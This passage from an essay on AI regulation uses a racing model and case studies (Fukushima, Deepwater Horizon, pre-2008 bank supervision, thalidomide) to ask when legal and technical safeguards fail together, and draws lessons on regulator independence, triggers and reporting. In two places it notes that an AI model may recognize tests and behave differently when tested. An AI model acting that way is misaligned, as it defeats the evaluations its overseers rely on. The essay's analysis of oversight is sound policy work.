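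The kind of rule matters a great deal in this model. If a law made every company use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, but let them race, the probability of catastrophe would still be 53.6%. The White House accord has the same weakness. Better audits could lower the risk somewhat, but each company would still gain as much from going faster.

Liability would not help much either. In the model, a catastrophe already destroys everything each company has at stake, which is the most a court could take, and the companies race anyway. They go too fast partly because each ignores the harm its speed does to the others' stakes, and partly because each hopes to win the commercial prize. Gan estimates that the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, or 44% in a version where full-speed development carries a 25% risk.

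Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies chose to race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how much a common rule could achieve if the scenario is right, but does not test the scenario. It also assumes that the danger ends once the companies reach the final stage.

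A more basic limit is that a national law does not bind rivals abroad. Amodei accepts this and argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. If the recent four-month lag of the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, fairly measures that lead, American companies could slow down by about four months before Chinese developers caught up. The common rule in Gan's model adds 51 months. The two figures measure different things, but they are so far apart that an American law alone could probably provide only a small part of that delay.

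That limit applies mainly to rules about speed. A law requiring safeguards that delay a release by a few days or slightly reduce performance would use up much less of the lead, and it would stop American companies from weakening safety to get ahead of one another. Day-to-day pressure from domestic rivals may also be stronger than pressure from foreign ones, since a customer can switch from Anthropic to OpenAI in an afternoon.

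A successful rule would make the technical safeguards depend on the law. If developers pay for a protection only because a statute makes every rival pay too, repealing the statute would weaken both the legal and the technical safeguards. In the two-state example, suppose that a binding rule cuts the time companies spend racing from 30% to 10%. The risk of joint failure falls from 0.039 to about 0.015, but it rises from twice to 2.3 times what it would be if the safeguards were independent. As long as the rule lasted, people would be safer even though the safeguards had become less independent.

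## Joint and separate failures in other industries

AI companies have too short a record to show how often their technical safeguards and the law fail together. Nuclear power, oil drilling, banking and medicine have longer records, and investigators with access to internal documents have examined why nobody prevented their worst disasters. At Fukushima, on the Deepwater Horizon and in American mortgage lending before 2008, regulators failed along with the companies. The company that developed the sedative thalidomide failed to test it properly, but an American drug reviewer kept it off the US market.

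### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Backup generators started, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 13 meters high flooded generators, batteries and switching equipment, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had put these reactors 10 meters above sea level, behind a breakwater 5.5 meters high.

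TEPCO had revised its estimate of the highest likely tsunami several times, as the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) recounts.

| Year | Highest expected tsunami | Basis | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | 3.1 m | A tsunami from Chile in 1960 | Designed the plant for it |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Raised the seawater pumps |
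| 2008 | 10.2 m, reaching 15.7 m on land | A large earthquake anywhere along the nearby ocean trench | Asked for more studies |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer data | Raised the pumps again |

TEPCO said nobody had recorded an earthquake of about magnitude 8 off Fukushima, and neither the civil engineers nor the government expected one there. The National Research Council still found TEPCO's lack of urgency puzzling, because it had acted on new information about earthquakes in the same years. A higher wall might not have been enough, since the harbor needed openings to the sea. But TEPCO could have sealed doorways and moved generators and batteries uphill, which might have reduced the damage.

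Those measures were probably worth a lot of money. Research from 2001 suggested that very large tsunamis struck Japan's east coast every 800 to 1,100 years. If they strike at random about once every 1,000 years, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4% chance of being hit by one. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at roughly $200 billion, so the expected loss was about $8 billion. Precautions that halved the risk would have been worth up to $4 billion.

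The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew part of this. The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in ’06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012) reports that participants in a 2006 study session recognized that a 14-meter tsunami could flood the turbine buildings and knock out the power equipment. The Japanese parliament's 2012 inquiry found that NISA knew TEPCO had taken no precautions against this but gave the company no specific instructions. NISA did not learn of the 2008 estimates until March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami, according to *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*.

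The parliamentary inquiry called the Fukushima disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. NISA, the nuclear regulator, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The inquiry also found that power companies were improperly involved in choosing the civil engineers' method for assessing tsunami risk, and that NISA adopted the method as a standard without checking it. In 1993 another government safety body decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all power, then asked the power companies to write the justification.

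The company and its regulator therefore relied on the same method, so an error in it misled both. The standard also gave TEPCO an excuse. The 10-year Investigation Commission (2026) cites an earlier independent inquiry's view that power companies could defend themselves by saying they had met the government's standards. An AI developer that has passed an official review could use a similar defense.

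Competition had little to do with the failure of safeguards at Fukushima, since TEPCO dominated its region's electricity market. The parliamentary inquiry found that power companies resisted stricter rules because the rules might interrupt their reactors' operation and help opponents in court. Slowing a race between companies would not by itself stop legal and technical safeguards from failing together if the regulator and the company still share a method and an interest in keeping the plant open.

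The Onagawa plant, owned by another company, was closer to the earthquake and was also hit by a 13-meter wave. Its main buildings stood 14.8 meters above sea level and stayed dry, and one of its five outside power lines survived. Onagawa had the same weak regulator, so the difference in outcome came from its owner's more cautious design.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas and oil burst from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico with the Deepwater Horizon rig. An explosion killed 11 people. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, puts the spill at 4.9 million barrels, about 20 times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* lost. The cement meant to seal the well failed, and the crew misread the pressure test that should have revealed the bad seal. The blowout preventer, a device on the seabed meant to close the well in an emergency, did not stop the flow.

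President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate the causes of the spill. The commission listed nine decisions by BP and its contractors that increased the risk. A safer alternative existed for each decision, and seven of the nine decisions saved time. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and $58 million over budget.

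The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) had approved one of the nine, placing a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed. It had no rule requiring the pressure test that the crew misread. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and policed their safety. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission as saying that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". Bob Graham, one of the commission's chairmen, said that revenue consistently came before safety, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

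The conflict affected both the agency's rules and its resources. For years MMS tried to require companies to run a documented system for managing risks, but industry opposition delayed the rule until five months after the explosion. MMS also dropped a plan to collect more data on accidents after companies complained about the cost and the White House budget office agreed with them, so no law required companies to report near misses. The agency's budget shrank or stayed flat over 20 years in which deepwater production boomed. The Center for Public Integrity (2018) found that MMS had fewer than 60 inspectors for more than 3,000 offshore facilities.

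The commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses played a role in the blowout, according to a passage quoted by the industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy. Investigators had caught some MMS employees accepting lavish gifts from oil companies and using cocaine at industry events. But an agency of honest inspectors could have failed in the same way, because it would still have had too little money and few rules to enforce.

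The common cause was the money to be made from drilling quickly. Delays were expensive for BP, even though it was not racing a rival to the same oil, and the government wanted the revenue. The industry also had no incentive to wait for stricter rules, and the commission found that complacency was widespread in companies and government.

Liability didn't prevent the disaster either, although BP was one of the few companies able to pay the bill, which eventually passed $60 billion. BP's ability to pay helped the victims, but the threat of such a bill had not persuaded managers to spend a few more days on the well. The same threat may have prevented other accidents, but this case doesn't show how many.

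Some evidence suggests that better regulation helps. According to Weaver, offshore workers in US waters died more than four times as often per hour worked as those in European waters from 2004 to 2009. The commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely reason. Around the North Sea, a company has to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that it has found and controlled the risks of a particular operation. But many offshore deaths have ordinary causes, such as falls and helicopter crashes, so the comparison is weaker evidence about whether regulation prevents blowouts.

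### Choosing a supervisor before 2008

American banks could choose among several kinds of charter, and the charter determined which agency supervised them. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings institutions, was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. If it was too strict, a firm could change its charter and take its fees elsewhere. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to OTS from a rival agency. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that firms' freedom to pick regulators became "a race to the weakest supervisor".

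This weakened supervision of Washington Mutual, a bank with about $300 billion in assets that supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). A bank's equivalent of an engineering safeguard is its own risk control, such as checking whether borrowers can repay. Washington Mutual's controls were poor, and it made many loans without proof of the borrower's income. According to a 2011 US Senate investigation, OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008. OTS took no formal action until 2008, the year the bank became the largest in American history to fail.

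Two other protections should have helped. A 1991 law required supervisors to restrict a bank when its capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, fell below fixed levels. The law was meant to make reluctant supervisors act, but Washington Mutual still met the capital standard when it collapsed, because its accounts did not yet show the losses to come. The agency that insures deposits, the FDIC, could also examine the bank, and it had its own money at stake. The Senate investigators found that OTS kept the FDIC out of examinations and refused to let it see loan files.

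The investment banks had even more freedom. Five of them accepted supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission under a voluntary program that began in 2004. Of the five, Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then ended the program and said it had become clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

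Competition played a bigger part in this crisis than in Fukushima or Deepwater Horizon. Lenders that refused risky borrowers lost business to those that didn't. Because firms could choose their supervisor, this pressure also reached supervisors, who could lose fees if they refused risky lenders. Banks and supervisors also both believed that house prices would not fall across the whole country. The crisis had many other causes, including firms that no bank supervisor covered, and banks with stricter supervisors failed too.

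The competing private inspectors that Ball proposes for AI would have a similar weakness, unless officials were willing to close any inspector that attracted customers by being lenient. Trout prefers a single AI insurer for much the same reason.

### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal started selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 without properly testing whether it was safe in pregnancy. Many pregnant women took it for nausea, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe damage, often with shortened or missing limbs. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier.

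A 1938 act required a company to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but allowed it to start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey and her colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found Merrell's evidence inadequate and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete. Each time, Merrell had to submit it again and the 60 days started over. Merrell contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to Kelsey's superiors, who supported her.

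Kelsey did not know that thalidomide harmed fetuses. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about patients who had suffered nerve damage after taking it. She asked Merrell about the nerve damage. She then reasoned that such a drug might also affect a fetus, and asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. During the Second World War she had studied how pregnant rabbits and their fetuses broke down a malaria drug, so she knew that a fetus can react differently from an adult. In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to the birth defects. Grünenthal withdrew the drug that month, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

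Merrell was under commercial pressure to start selling quickly, but Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, was not. Congress funded the FDA, Merrell could not apply to another American agency, and Kelsey used evidence from outside the company's file. Merrell also had to supply the missing data, so Kelsey could stop the drug without proving that it was dangerous.

The approval requirement did not keep thalidomide from all American patients, because the law let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors as experiments. Merrell sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, who gave the drug to almost 20,000 patients, often without telling them it was experimental. The FDA later found 17 affected births in the United States, including some where the mother had obtained the drug abroad. In 1962, Congress closed much of this gap and ended the rule that approved a drug automatically if the FDA did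 not object in time. An AI law that covers only public releases has a similar gap.

### What keeps a legal safeguard independent

The safety regulator should not depend on the industry's growth. After the oil spill, the US government first put leasing and safety in separate divisions of one bureau. The commission's chairmen objected that every division still reported to the same official, and the commission wanted a safety agency whose director served a fixed term of five or six years. The government then gave leasing to one new agency and safety to another, as the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021) describes.

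In December 2026, no major AI regulator was separate from the government bodies that promote the industry. CAISI, which tests models for the US government, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes the use of AI. New York comes closer, because the financial regulator that will apply its RAISE Act has no particular duty to help AI companies grow. However, separate agencies need two sets of scarce experts and may give companies conflicting instructions.

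Funding a regulator separately, through industry fees, can weaken it if companies can avoid the fees by choosing another regulator. OTS depended on fees from companies that could do this, and it became weaker as a result. The oil commission also wanted companies to pay for their own regulation through fees, which at the time covered only about 3% of the regulator's budget, but every company drilling in federal waters would have to pay, however strict the agency was. A compulsory fee on large AI developers could support a regulator in the same way. Fees for a review that developers could decline, or could get from a competing body, would give the reviewer a reason to please them.

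Putting the burden of proof on the applicant helps when there is little evidence. In the United States, neither the June 2026 order nor California's SB 53 puts that burden on a developer releasing a model. If the 30-day review period ends without an objection, the developer can release the model, much as Merrell could have gone ahead after 60 days. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to wait for approval. China's registration system comes closest to putting the burden on the developer, although it mostly tests the content of a model's output.

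The drawback is that useful products take longer to reach people, and some never do. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter drug law of 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and done patients more harm than good. Other economists disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. The law also required proof that a drug worked, which is more demanding than proof of safety. AI developers could fairly make a similar objection about defensive hacking tools. A licensing law could reduce these delays and losses by requiring proof only for the most dangerous abilities.

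Automatic triggers require action even when the person in charge would rather wait. If Japanese law had required TEPCO to report any tsunami estimate above the height of its reactors and to protect its generators within a year, the company could not have responded to the 2008 calculation only by asking for more studies. In AI, the EU's and California's computing thresholds trigger duties without an official's decision, although the EU lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. These duties are mostly to assess, publish and report, and neither threshold halts a release. Anthropic's original safety policy went further by requiring a pause, but the company could remove that requirement and did so in 2026.

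Setting a trigger low stops many harmless projects, but a high one may take effect too late, as the capital rule did at Washington Mutual. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger, and a trigger based on dangerous abilities would depend on tests that a model may recognize as tests. Companies also have a reason to stop looking for dangers if finding one will be expensive. TEPCO might never have made its 2008 calculation if the law had required it to act on the result.

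Having more than one enforcer helps only if a company cannot choose between them. Suppose that three supervisors each miss a particular danger 20% of the time, independently of one another. If the company needs approval from all three, the danger gets through only when they all miss it:

0.2³ = 0.8% of the time.

If it needs approval from just one and can find out which will say yes, the danger gets through whenever at least one misses it:

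1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the time.

A single supervisor would do better than that, at 20%.

American AI law has several enforcers, at least while the state laws survive, but California's SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models each have only one. Companies complain, with some justification, that several sets of rules mean repeated paperwork and conflicting demands. Legislators could limit this by agreeing on one reporting form while letting each enforcer investigate separately. Each enforcer would also need its own access to the evidence, which the FDIC lacked at Washington Mutual.

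Protected reporting gives regulators information that a company's managers would prefer to keep to themselves. In 2000 an inspector who had worked at Fukushima told Japanese regulators that TEPCO was hiding cracks in a reactor part, and the regulators gave his name to the company. After the oil spill, the commission asked Congress to protect offshore workers who report safety lapses, and wanted companies to report near misses publicly. SB 53 already protects some AI staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but its incident reports are not public. Officials need time to check complaints, some of which will be wrong, and attackers could learn from a published report how to repeat a near miss.

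### How far the comparison goes

People remember these four cases because of how they ended. If thalidomide had proved harmless, Kelsey might be known as a slow official who kept a good sedative from the public. Investigators who know that a tsunami came can single out the 2008 estimate, but TEPCO's managers had several conflicting estimates, and companies receive many warnings that turn out to be wrong. A fair test would also count the warnings that regulators rightly ignored and the safe products they delayed.

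Studying disasters also exaggerates how often safeguards fail together. If harm happens only when both the technical and the legal safeguard fail, both will have failed in every disaster, even if their failures are independent. The disasters are evidence of a common cause only because investigators found one in the records, such as the tsunami method that TEPCO and NISA both used. The disasters can't show how strongly the failures were correlated, because nobody has counted the accidents that one safeguard prevented after the other had failed.

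AI also changes much faster than drugs do. Kelsey's review lasted about 18 months, long enough for four or five jumps in AI ability at the rate Willison counted. The drug stayed the same while she waited for evidence from other countries, but a developer can change a model every few weeks, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. A reviewer of AI models who copied Kelsey's method would need a law that paused the review deadline until the developer answered, and would have to ask new questions whenever the model changed.
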